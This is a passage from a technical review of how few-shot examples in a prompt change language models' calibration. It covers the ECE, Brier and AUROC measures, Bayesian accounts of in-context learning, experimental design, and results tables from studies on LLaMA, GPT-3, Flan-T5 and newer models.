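If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", two solved examples about France and Japan show that the answer should be only a city's name. This shortens the answer and rules out replies such as "a planned city in the south-east". But the examples contain nothing about Australia, so a model that splits its probability between Canberra and Sydney will probably still do so.

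Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much each part of an example matters. They gave 12 models 16 examples each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences typically lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly help a model find a task it already learned in training. These figures are averages, and there were exceptions, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a financial news dataset.

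Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar conclusion for four instruction-tuned models. They checked whether each reply named an allowed label, and whether it did so in a form that the scoring script recognised. Much of the gain from five examples came from replies that had previously failed one of these checks. Among replies that were valid under both prompts, about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. (They call this last component "discrimination", but it is a change in accuracy, not what AUROC measures.)

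Examples also suggest how common each answer is. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. On fact questions, half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only about a quarter should have.

When a task is new to a model, examples can supply information it lacks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested whether models could identify which of two co-authors had written a private message. No model could have learned this in training, but with examples LLaMA-2 did better than chance.

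### What the theories predict for confidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a language model learns in training to infer what kind of document it is reading, and applies the same inference to a prompt. The probability of an answer is then an average over the tasks the prompt might be posing:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

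Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose that without the first two lines the model treats nationality and occupation as equally likely tasks. It gives "Polish" a probability of 0.8 if the task is nationality, and "a physicist" a probability of 0.9 if the task is occupation. Zero-shot, "a physicist" gets 0.45 and "Polish" gets 0.40, so the model answers "a physicist". If the two examples raise the probability of the nationality task to 0.98, the model answers "Polish" with a confidence of 0.78. The examples lead the model to the intended answer and make it much more confident, without changing its knowledge of Curie's nationality.

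On this account, examples raise confidence towards a ceiling set by what the model learned in training. If the model is right on 80% of the questions where that ceiling is 0.8, examples remove underconfidence caused by uncertainty about the task. If it is right on only 60% of them, examples remove uncertainty that had masked its overconfidence. The theory is therefore compatible with both outcomes that Zhang and colleagues saw in LLaMA-30B. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly divides a model's error into its distance from an ideal Bayesian predictor and the remaining uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the context grows.

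Kossen and colleagues found that random labels in the examples affect a model's confidence. If examples only helped a model find the task, as Min and colleagues suggest, random labels should barely affect it. With random labels, LLaMA-2-70B gave the correct label a lower probability on all nine tasks tested, and on SST-2 the typical probability fell by about 40%. Only one Falcon model lost much accuracy on SST-2, but the probabilities of all the Falcon models became less accurate and more spread out. With correct labels, the probabilities kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. Because examples can change confidence without changing accuracy, a comparison should cover several values of *k*.

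Real models also depart from the Bayesian ideal. A Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent would ignore their order, but reordering them can greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models sequences of random outcomes, such as biased coin flips, for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few outcomes, and its uncertainty fell too slowly as it saw more. Few-shot prompts contain few examples, so they may themselves cause some overconfidence.

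Falck and colleagues also found that models' predictions can drift as they generate more outcomes, which should not happen on average in a Bayesian learner. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered the same commonsense question repeatedly in one output, and its answer probabilities shifted over about the first five answers before settling. Samples for consistency confidence should therefore come from separate calls, not from a list of answers in one reply.

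### How confidence can move on its own

Examples can change token-probability confidence just by making the form of the answer more predictable. Suppose a model that labels film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, and spreads the rest over words that are not labels. After a few examples, it gives "positive" 0.72 and "negative" 0.24. Confidence has more than doubled, but the model still considers "positive" three times as likely as "negative". Renormalising, which means dividing each label's probability by the total for all allowed labels, gives 0.75 in both cases:

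$$\tilde p(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')}$$

This effect probably explains part of the rise in confidence that Zhang and colleagues observed on AGNews. The dataset has four topics, so a renormalised confidence in the top topic can't be below 0.25. LLaMA-30B's zero-shot mean of 0.214 implies that at least 14% of its probability went to non-label tokens.

For longer answers, a common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 12-token sentence scores 0.28 and a three-token answer scores 0.73. Few-shot examples that shorten the answer therefore raise this measure even if the model's confidence in the content is no higher.

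Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem. Perplexity, a common average of this kind, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower perplexity means higher confidence. Suppose an answer has four tokens of standard wording and one that names the city. With a zero-shot prompt, each standard token has a probability of 0.5 and the city has 0.4, which gives a perplexity of 2.1. If examples make the wording familiar and raise the probability of each standard token to 0.99, perplexity drops to 1.2, even though the city's probability is still 0.4. Measuring only the tokens that name the city avoids this problem.

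Length also affects averaged measures, but in the opposite direction. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that as Llama 3.1 8B's outputs got longer, the product of token probabilities fell, indicating less confidence, but perplexity also fell, indicating more. They correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracting the predicted value from the measured one. The corrected score can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so it has no ECE.

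### Running the comparison

Both prompts should use the same questions and answer format. The zero-shot prompt should state the allowed answers and the format in words, since otherwise any gain from the examples could come from supplying that missing instruction. Long and colleagues found that instructions listing the labels did about as well as examples, on average.

How much an instruction is worth depends on the model and on how reliable the instruction is. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a task description by the number of examples that would reduce error by the same amount. In their mathematical model, one very precise description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal learner estimating a five-number rule, but fewer than five if there is a 10% chance that it describes the wrong task. The language models they tested underused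 precise descriptions unless reasoning was on, which suggests that good instructions will replace examples more fully for reasoning models than for others.

Small errors in setup can greatly change the measured results. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt on seven models. It measured accuracy rather than calibration, but the problems it caught would distort both. In its first version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct option was A for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.6% with a zero-shot prompt, but 10% after the options were shuffled. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scoring script found no final answer in 96% of the same model's zero-shot replies and gave it a score of 4%. A more forgiving search of those replies gave 45%. Researchers should report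 unreadable replies separately, because otherwise a prompt that fixes the format will appear to have improved the model's knowledge.

Token probabilities need renormalising over the allowed labels under both prompts. The labels' total probability before renormalising is also worth reporting, because it shows how much the examples changed the format of the model's answers.

A single few-shot prompt is one draw from many possible ones. Min et al. and Long et al. both used five random draws of examples for most of their tests. Each draw should have equal numbers of each label. Order matters too, so each draw should appear in more than one order, with a different label last each time. The examples should come from outside the test set. A prompt whose examples have random labels is a useful control. It keeps the format and length the same, so any change in confidence it shares with the normal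 few-shot prompt probably doesn't come from correct labels.

The method of judging correctness can create a false link between confidence and accuracy. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, favours short answers. The product of token probabilities, used as a confidence score, also favours short answers, so it agrees with ROUGE-L partly because of length. Answer length alone was competitive with real confidence scores when word-overlap measures were used to judge correctness, but came last when a language model was the judge. Few-shot examples that shorten answers could therefore seem to improve both accuracy and AUROC. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as judge, after checking it against human ratings. The same judge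 should score both prompts, and it should not be the model whose confidence is under test, because its errors in judging may be related to its errors in answering.

The last step is to check whether the differences between the prompts could be due to chance. A paired bootstrap does this by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping both prompts' results for each one, and recalculating the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

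Pairing makes the interval narrower because both prompts are tested on the same hard questions. Suppose that on 500 questions accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, with 40 answers going from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The paired interval for the gain is about 1 to 7 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give about −2 to 10, which includes zero. If several sets of few-shot examples were drawn, the program should resample those sets as well. Intervals for the signed gap and the Brier score are more reliable than those for ECE, because resampling tends to inflate ECE.

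### Separating answering from asking for confidence

Few-shot examples can change both a model's answer and the confidence it states. Many prompts request both at once, which mixes the two effects. To separate them, an experimenter can collect the answers first and ask for confidence in a new call. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a second call in which the model sees the question and its earlier answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

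Each call can then have examples or not, which gives four combinations. The numbers are invented:

| | Confidence request without examples | Confidence request with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a zero-shot prompt | Accuracy 60%, confidence 85%, gap +25 | Accuracy 60%, confidence 72%, gap +12 |
| Answers from a few-shot prompt | Accuracy 70%, confidence 86%, gap +16 | Accuracy 70%, confidence 75%, gap +5 |

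The top-left cell is the baseline. The top-right cell keeps the same answers, so accuracy can't change, and the 13-point fall in the gap comes entirely from how the model reports its confidence. The bottom-left cell applies the baseline's confidence request to the few-shot answers. Its gap is 9 points smaller than the baseline's, almost entirely because more answers are right. The bottom-right cell combines both sets of examples. Their separate effects add up to 22 points, but together they reduce the gap by 20, so they overlap slightly. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show the 20-point improvement but not what caused it.

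Xia and colleagues found that rewording alone can change a model's confidence, so the confidence request should have the same wording in all four cells. The confidence values in the examples need to vary, or the model may repeat them.

Examples in the confidence request do not always help. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) added three examples to prompts that asked models to state their confidence. The Brier scores of all three models improved slightly on GSM8K but got worse on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.246 to 0.272.

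An experimenter can make a similar separation for other sources of confidence. With an open model, they can save the zero-shot answers and calculate the probability of each under the few-shot prompt. For consistency confidence, they can calculate the share of few-shot samples that agree with the saved zero-shot answer.

### Questions with the same answer under both prompts

A few-shot prompt can change which questions a model gets right even if accuracy stays the same. It therefore helps to repeat the analysis on only the questions where the model gives the same answer under both prompts. Correctness is identical on these questions, so any difference in ECE, Brier score or AUROC must come from the confidence values.

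Overconfidence can grow on the questions where both prompts give the same answer, even as it shrinks overall. Of the 500 questions in the bootstrap example, suppose 400 got the same answer from both prompts, and 330 of those answers were right. With the few-shot prompt, mean confidence rises from 86% to 88% on these 400 and stays at 70% on the other 100. The signed gap on the 400 therefore grows from +3.5 to +5.5 points. Over all 500, it shrinks from +12.8 to +10.4, because better answers on the other 100 raise overall accuracy by more than mean confidence rises.

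These questions tend to be easier than the rest (here the model answers 82.5% correctly), so they do not show how well calibrated the model is overall. Researchers should report the number of these questions and the model's accuracy on them.

### A checklist for reading a published comparison

| Question | What may be wrong if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the paper name the source of the confidence and say how it combined the tokens? | Other studies may have measured something different. |
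| Does the zero-shot prompt state the allowed answers and the format? | The examples may only be replacing a missing instruction. |
| Do the label probabilities add up to 1? | Low zero-shot confidence may reflect probability on words that are not labels. |
| Does the paper give answer lengths and the number of unreadable replies for each prompt? | Changes in format may look like changes in confidence or knowledge. |
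| Does it use several draws and orders of examples, with balanced labels? | The result may depend on one lucky or unlucky prompt. |
| Do the correct options vary in position? | A model that prefers one position may look accurate. |
| Did the same judge, checked against people, score both prompts? | Shorter answers may have received better scores. |
| Does the paper give a paired interval for the difference? | The difference may be due to chance, or a real one may have gone unnoticed. |
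| Did both prompts ask for confidence in the same way? | The change may come from the request and not from the answers. |
| Does the paper report questions with the same answer under both prompts separately? | A fall in ECE may come only from higher accuracy. |

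## Token probabilities as examples are added to the prompt

Token-probability confidence is simplest to study in classification and multiple-choice tasks. Every answer is a label from a fixed list, so researchers can usually read the probability of the chosen label directly, without combining the probabilities of many tokens or deciding which wordings count as the same answer.

### Two early results that disagree

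Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. Using their lettered format, they compared prompts with no examples to prompts with five examples drawn at random from the same task. They calculated ECE with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Calibration was usually good without examples and better with five. It also improved with model size in almost all cases. They plotted these ECEs but did not give their values, so the size of the improvement is known only roughly.

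Across the BIG-Bench tasks, the models' accuracy had no visible relationship to their ECE. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, because even the largest model avoided that option. Putting 5 or 20 examples in the prompt did not fix the problem.

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) found no such benefit from examples. They gave a version of GPT-3 between 2 and 64 examples from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. These questions are open-ended, so Si and colleagues used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the confidence. The table's last column is the uncertainty term of the Brier score, calculated from their accuracies.

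| Examples | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.117 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.405 | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| 64 | 0.428 | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rises each time examples are added, but ECE doubles by eight examples and then falls most of the way back. Si and colleagues concluded that more examples improve accuracy but not necessarily calibration, and noted that most of the error was overconfidence. The Brier score is 0.013 higher with 64 examples than with 2, but 0.012 of that increase comes from the uncertainty term, which rose because accuracy moved closer to 50%. The model's confidence is therefore about as good with 64 examples as with 2. With eight it is much worse, and the Brier score is higher than the model would get by giving every answer a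 confidence of 0.388. The table has only one result for each number of examples, so the peak at eight may be due to the particular examples used.

GPT-3 was poorly calibrated, but its confidence was still informative. With 16 examples, the model answered 40.5% of all questions correctly, but 83.1% of the tenth in which it was most confident. The source of the examples also made little difference. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.016 with examples from Natural Questions and 0.038 with examples from TriviaQA itself, and accuracy was almost the same.

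### LLaMA with zero to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of small numbers of examples. They tested LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, using 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. They drew new examples from the training set for each test question, averaged each experiment over ten runs and calculated ECE with ten bins. The table gives their main results for LLaMA-30B, with ECE first and accuracy second.

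| Dataset | 0 examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.261 / 0.370 | 0.043 / 0.830 | 0.049 / 0.821 | 0.047 / 0.855 |
| SST-2 | 0.083 / 0.607 | 0.163 / 0.930 | 0.112 / 0.964 | 0.080 / 0.964 |
| CB | 0.069 / 0.500 | 0.312 / 0.696 | 0.192 / 0.814 | 0.181 / 0.796 |
| RTE | 0.023 / 0.672 | 0.051 / 0.742 | 0.048 / 0.748 | 0.058 / 0.752 |
| StrategyQA | 0.204 / 0.450 | 0.154 / 0.619 | 0.161 / 0.672 | 0.152 / 0.665 |
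| World Tree | 0.112 / 0.534 | 0.211 / 0.570 | 0.206 / 0.646 | too long for the model |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 / 0.356 | 0.232 / 0.589 | 0.283 / 0.644 | 0.289 / 0.653 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 / 0.386 | 0.231 / 0.561 | 0.206 / 0.648 | 0.191 / 0.662 |

The first four datasets are classification tasks. In RTE and CB, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a given text. The other four are question-answering tasks that need some reasoning. Between no examples and the largest number tested, accuracy rose on all eight datasets, while ECE fell on three and rose on five.

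Zhang and colleagues report that calibration error (ECE) generally rises over the first few examples, then falls. The results for SST-2 and the smaller models fit this pattern well. Across the three model sizes and four classification datasets, ECE was lower with eight examples than with one in 10 of 12 cases, but lower with eight than with none in only 4. Adding more examples therefore reversed much of the increase in error from the first example, but usually not all of it.

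An appendix table in the same paper gives the same accuracies for SST-2 but different ECEs: 0.106 with no examples, 0.339 with one and 0.287 with eight, which would mean that eight examples leave calibration far worse than none. The main table is more believable because its results resemble those of the 7B and 13B models, whose ECEs with eight examples were 0.064 and 0.053. The appendix figures also jump from 0.126 with three examples to 0.310 with four.

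### Underconfident on film reviews, overconfident on reasoning

The ECEs on SST-2 and OpenBookQA are errors in opposite directions. On SST-2, accuracy alone is enough to establish the direction. No bin can have a confidence above 1, so overconfidence can add at most the share of wrong answers to ECE:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\max(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b,\,0)\;\le\;\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(1-\text{acc}_b)=1-\text{accuracy}$$

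With eight examples, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on SST-2 is 0.964, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.036 of its ECE of 0.080. The remaining 0.044 or more is underconfidence. With one example, underconfidence accounts for at least 0.093 of the ECE of 0.163. The first example taught the model to label reviews correctly, but its confidence remained below its accuracy. A user who has a person check low-confidence answers would waste some effort on correct ones, but would not be misled into trusting wrong ones.

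Zhang and colleagues found that the models were consistently overconfident on the reasoning tasks with four examples. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, nearly all the 13B and 30B models' answers had a confidence above 0.8, although LLaMA-30B got only about 65% of them right.

LLaMA-30B's ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.036 with no examples and 0.191 with eight, but the low zero-shot figure is weak evidence that the model's confidence was useful. Its zero-shot accuracy was 0.386, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four options. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it must have been between 0.35 and 0.42. A model that gave every answer a confidence of about 0.39, right or wrong, would match these figures and have an AUROC of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did not report AUROC or a Brier score for this comparison. Eight examples may well have made the model's confidence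 more informative as well as too high.

On the reasoning tasks, each example also contained a written explanation before its answer, which led the model to write its own explanation before choosing a label. The zero-shot prompt contained no explanation, so the rise in ECE on OpenBookQA, from 0.036 with no examples to 0.231 with one, combines the effect of an example with the effect of writing out reasoning. Comparing one example with eight removes most of this problem, because both prompts contain explanations. Between one and eight examples, ECE fell from 0.231 to 0.191 on OpenBookQA, hardly changed on StrategyQA and rose from 0.232 to 0.289 on CommonsenseQA. The additional examples raised accuracy on all three tasks but had no consistent effect on calibration.

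### What the first example changes

The first example changes a base model's confidence much more than the next seven do. On CB, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B's mean confidence rose from 0.193 with no examples to 0.566 with one and 0.577 with eight. On DBpedia, where the model sorts texts into topics, it rose from 0.078 to 0.578 and then to 0.671.

Much of this is the model learning which words count as answers. CB has three labels, so a mean confidence of 0.193 leaves at least 42% of the probability for words that are not labels. The same happened on AGNews, where the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities was 3.92 with no examples. Four equally likely labels would give only 1.39 (or 2, if measured in bits), so the model was spreading its probability over many other words. One example cut the entropy to 0.65.

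However, these mean confidences do not reliably indicate whether the model was overconfident or underconfident in the zero-shot setting. On CB, accuracy was 0.5 and mean confidence was 0.193, which would make the ECE at least 0.307, but the main table gives 0.069. Zhang and colleagues may have renormalised the label probabilities before calculating ECE.

They also tested whether it is the number of examples that helps or their variety. LLaMA-7B labelled the reviews in SST-2 with three kinds of prompt:

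| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.740 | 0.098 |
| Eight different examples | 0.954 | 0.064 |
| One example, repeated eight times | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| One example, with its text repeated but its label given once | 0.607 | 0.219 |

Repeating an example raised accuracy a little but did not improve calibration, while eight different examples improved both. A longer prompt and more repetition of the format are therefore not enough to improve calibration. Different examples probably help because they show a wider range of reviews for each label, and because no single review dominates the prompt.

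More examples can also raise confidence in answers that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked at 100 random reasoning questions and found that larger models and longer prompts produced more wrong answers with high confidence. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem using a second measure, macro-average calibration error (MacroCE). This scores right and wrong answers separately and gives the two groups equal weight:

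$$\text{MacroCE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\text{mean of }(1-p_i)\text{ over right answers}\;+\;\text{mean of }p_i\text{ over wrong answers}\Bigr)$$

A model that always reports 0.9 has a MacroCE of 0.5 whatever its accuracy, because its confidence is 0.1 too low on right answers and 0.9 too high on wrong ones. Higher accuracy alone can therefore lower its ECE but not its MacroCE. In the FaR experiments, adding examples lowered ECE but not MacroCE. The paper suggests that examples make a model more reliable on questions it can answer but also raise its confidence on very hard questions that it still gets wrong.

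### Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat

Zhang and colleagues also tested Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat, three instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each. Averaging over prompts with 0 to 8 examples, they concluded that these models were more accurate than base LLaMA models but less well calibrated, especially on reasoning tasks. Their detailed results for classification are more mixed. The table gives ECE with 0, 1 and 8 examples.

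| Model | SST-2 | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (base) | 0.018, 0.180, 0.040 | 0.044, 0.076, 0.083 | 0.102, 0.037, 0.053 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.039, 0.033, 0.037 | 0.165, 0.218, 0.172 | 0.164, 0.162, 0.127 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.041, 0.032, 0.021 | 0.234, 0.101, 0.052 | 0.063, 0.139, 0.109 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.139, 0.068, 0.026 | 0.175, 0.270, 0.193 | 0.043, 0.123, 0.065 |

With eight examples in the prompt, the effect of instruction tuning on calibration varied by task and model. All three tuned models were worse calibrated than the base model on AGNews but better on SST-2. On RTE, LLaMA2-Chat and Alpaca were much worse than the base model, while Vicuna was better.

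On SST-2, the tuned models' ECE also didn't rise after the first example. These models could already do the task without examples. Vicuna's zero-shot accuracy was 0.893, while the base model's was 0.530, about what guessing would give. One example raised the base model's accuracy to 0.754 and increased its ECE tenfold. This supports the idea that ECE rises early when a model is still learning what the task is. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna and Alpaca were already fairly accurate on AGNews without examples, and their ECEs still rose after the first one.

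### Examples compared with fine-tuning

Someone with a few dozen labelled examples could also use them to fine-tune the model, which changes its weights. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on seven classification datasets. Their main model was Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters. They put three examples in the few-shot prompt and fine-tuned the model on 50 labelled examples for every dataset except one, for which they used 800. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

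Their ECEs for SST-2 and RTE cannot be right. On SST-2, the zero-shot prompt had 94.7% accuracy and a reported ECE of 0.907. But the log loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct label, was only 0.147, so the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.86 on average ($e^{-0.147}$). With that accuracy and confidence, ECE could not have been higher than about 0.19. The same check rules out the ECE for RTE. The table leaves out both datasets. It gives the performance score first (accuracy for ANLI, F1 for the others) and ECE second.

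| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Does one text follow from another? | 52.3 / 0.356 | 52.2 / 0.351 | 61.6 / 0.316 |
| SST-5 | Rate a film review on five levels | 42.0 / 0.142 | 37.6 / 0.183 | 46.3 / 0.403 |
| NLU++ | Identify what a bank customer wants | 29.2 / 0.231 | 40.1 / 0.129 | 80.0 / 0.011 |
| Manifestos | Sort political statements by subject | 14.5 / 0.432 | 13.0 / 0.476 | 35.8 / 0.201 |
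| Hate Speech | Label a comment as hateful, neutral or supportive | 37.1 / 0.318 | 40.1 / 0.271 | 58.0 / 0.354 |

When Li and colleagues added examples to the prompt, expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the datasets where performance rose (NLU++ and Hate Speech) and rose where performance dropped (SST-5 and Manifestos). Neither changed much on ANLI. This pattern would be expected if the examples mostly changed accuracy and left confidence about the same.

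Fine-tuning improved performance on all five datasets, but its effect on calibration varied even more. It nearly removed the calibration error on NLU++ and almost tripled it on SST-5, where the model became very confident after training on only 50 reviews. Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for data the model has not seen, and examples in the prompt (with a correction to the output) for datasets it was trained on. The advice to use examples in the prompt is less secure because it relies heavily on SST-2 and RTE. The results also come from small models of one family, so they are weak evidence about current large models.

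### Dozens or hundreds of examples

Newer models can read much longer prompts. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Qwen1.5 7B, with up to hundreds of examples. The tests covered three easier tasks (AGNews, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA) and three harder ones, in which the model must work out the order of three, five or seven objects from a list of clues.

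They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the label probabilities, so lower entropy means higher confidence. For each question, they built prompts from six different sets of examples and averaged the label probabilities. The entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}H(p_l)\;+\;\text{disagreement between the sets}$$

Here $p_l$ is the model's probability distribution over labels with example set $l$, and $L$ is the number of sets. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive with one set and 0.5 with another. The average probability is 0.7, and the entropy of the averaged distribution is 0.61 nats. The separate entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.51, so disagreement between the sets adds the remaining 0.10.

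On the easier tasks, the first few examples removed most of the uncertainty, and later ones made little difference. On the harder tasks, uncertainty hardly fell until the prompt contained several hundred examples, when accuracy also improved substantially. Most of the reduction came from lower entropy within each set rather than less disagreement between sets. Repeating the same 4 or 10 examples did not have this effect, which agrees with the LLaMA-7B results on SST-2. Qwen1.5 was the exception, because on some of the harder tasks it was about as accurate and confident with 10 examples as with 240.

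Wang and colleagues recommend using more examples because this "enhances performance and bolsters reliability", but their results do not show that calibration improved. Accuracy and confidence both rose, and AUROC stayed high with little change, but they did not report ECE in this comparison. The same findings would hold if accuracy rose from 60% to 75% while mean confidence rose from 60% to 90%, which would make a well-calibrated model badly overconfident.

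Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured calibration with smooth ECE on newer instruction-tuned models. Their eight datasets include medical questions, toxic comments and decisions about when to call a software tool. Some labels are several tokens long and begin with the same tokens, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined". To get a probability for each label, they arranged the labels in a tree that branches where labels differ, and computed the model's probabilities along each branch.

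Accuracy usually rose with more examples, but calibration improved only slightly. Averaged over three open models, smooth ECE was 0.190 for prompts with 3 to 10 examples and 0.181 for prompts with 5 to 15. These ranges overlap, which makes the difference look smaller than it would between 3 examples and 15. On the tool-calling dataset When2Call, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable, so a change in accuracy can't explain the worse calibration.

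Choosing better examples helped more than adding them. Dhar and colleagues compared randomly chosen examples with those most similar to the test question:

| Model | Smooth ECE, random examples | Smooth ECE, similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four datasets) | 0.122 | 0.102 |

Similar examples lowered the average error for every model, but they raised Qwen3.5-9B's error from 0.163 to 0.184 on Wildguard, a set of safe and harmful prompts. Similar examples may also have made the models more accurate, in which case some of the improvement would have come from better answers rather than better confidence.

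Adding examples seems to reduce the instability caused by label order. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) tested prompts with 3, 5, 10 and 20 examples on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With few examples, the model was biased against labels that had appeared recently in the prompt, but this bias faded as the number of examples grew. More examples can therefore make results more repeatable even when average calibration barely changes.

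### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different numbers of examples. Kadavath and colleagues compared none with five, so they would have missed a rise in ECE that peaked at one. Si and colleagues started at two, so they could not tell whether the first example helped or hurt. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, calibration is better with eight examples than with one, but usually worse than with none, so the conclusion depends on the baseline.

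The zero-shot prompts also gave the models different amounts of information. Kadavath and colleagues listed the possible answers, while Zhang and colleagues' SST-2 prompt gave only the review and the word "Sentiment:". Without examples, the 7B and 13B models were right just 48.3% of the time on that prompt. They had to learn the labels from the first example, which caused large changes in both accuracy and confidence. When the prompt lists the options, the model has less to learn from an example, and adding one is less likely to disturb calibration.

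Zero-shot ECE predicts how examples will affect calibration better than zero-shot accuracy alone. LLaMA-30B had almost the same zero-shot accuracy on AGNews (0.370) and CommonsenseQA (0.356), but examples greatly reduced ECE on AGNews and greatly increased it on CommonsenseQA. Across the 12 combinations of model size and classification dataset, zero-shot ECE averaged 0.126 in the four where adding eight examples lowered ECE and 0.057 in the eight where it raised ECE. This is partly because an ECE close to zero has little room to fall. When a model is close to guessing and has a low ECE, a rise after adding examples may be an acceptable tradeoff, and AUROC or selective accuracy can show whether it is.

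Model size does not reliably predict how examples affect calibration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Kadavath and colleagues partly because models below 30 billion parameters perform poorly without examples. But Kadavath and colleagues also tested models as small as 800 million parameters, and LLaMA-30B was not consistently better calibrated than LLaMA-7B or 13B, and was the worst of the three with eight examples on SST-2. Among newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B are both small enough to run on one graphics card, yet with random examples Gemma's average error was twice Qwen's. Results for one model family are therefore a poor basis for predicting how examples will affect another, even one of similar size.

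## Open-ended questions across instruction-tuned model families

When a question comes with no list of options, the model answers in free text, and its token-probability confidence depends on the answer's wording and length as well as its content. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on such questions for 12 instruction-tuned models in *Influences on LLM Calibration*. (*Calibration Is Not Enough* is a separate study whose first author is also named Xia.) In most of the models, adding examples lowered calibration error but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

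### Twelve models and four prompts

The models come from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Qwen and Mixtral families. Seven are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and five are large, with 27 to 72 billion. The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and WikiQA (search queries with answers from Wikipedia). Each test set has 1,000 questions except WikiQA's, which has 293.

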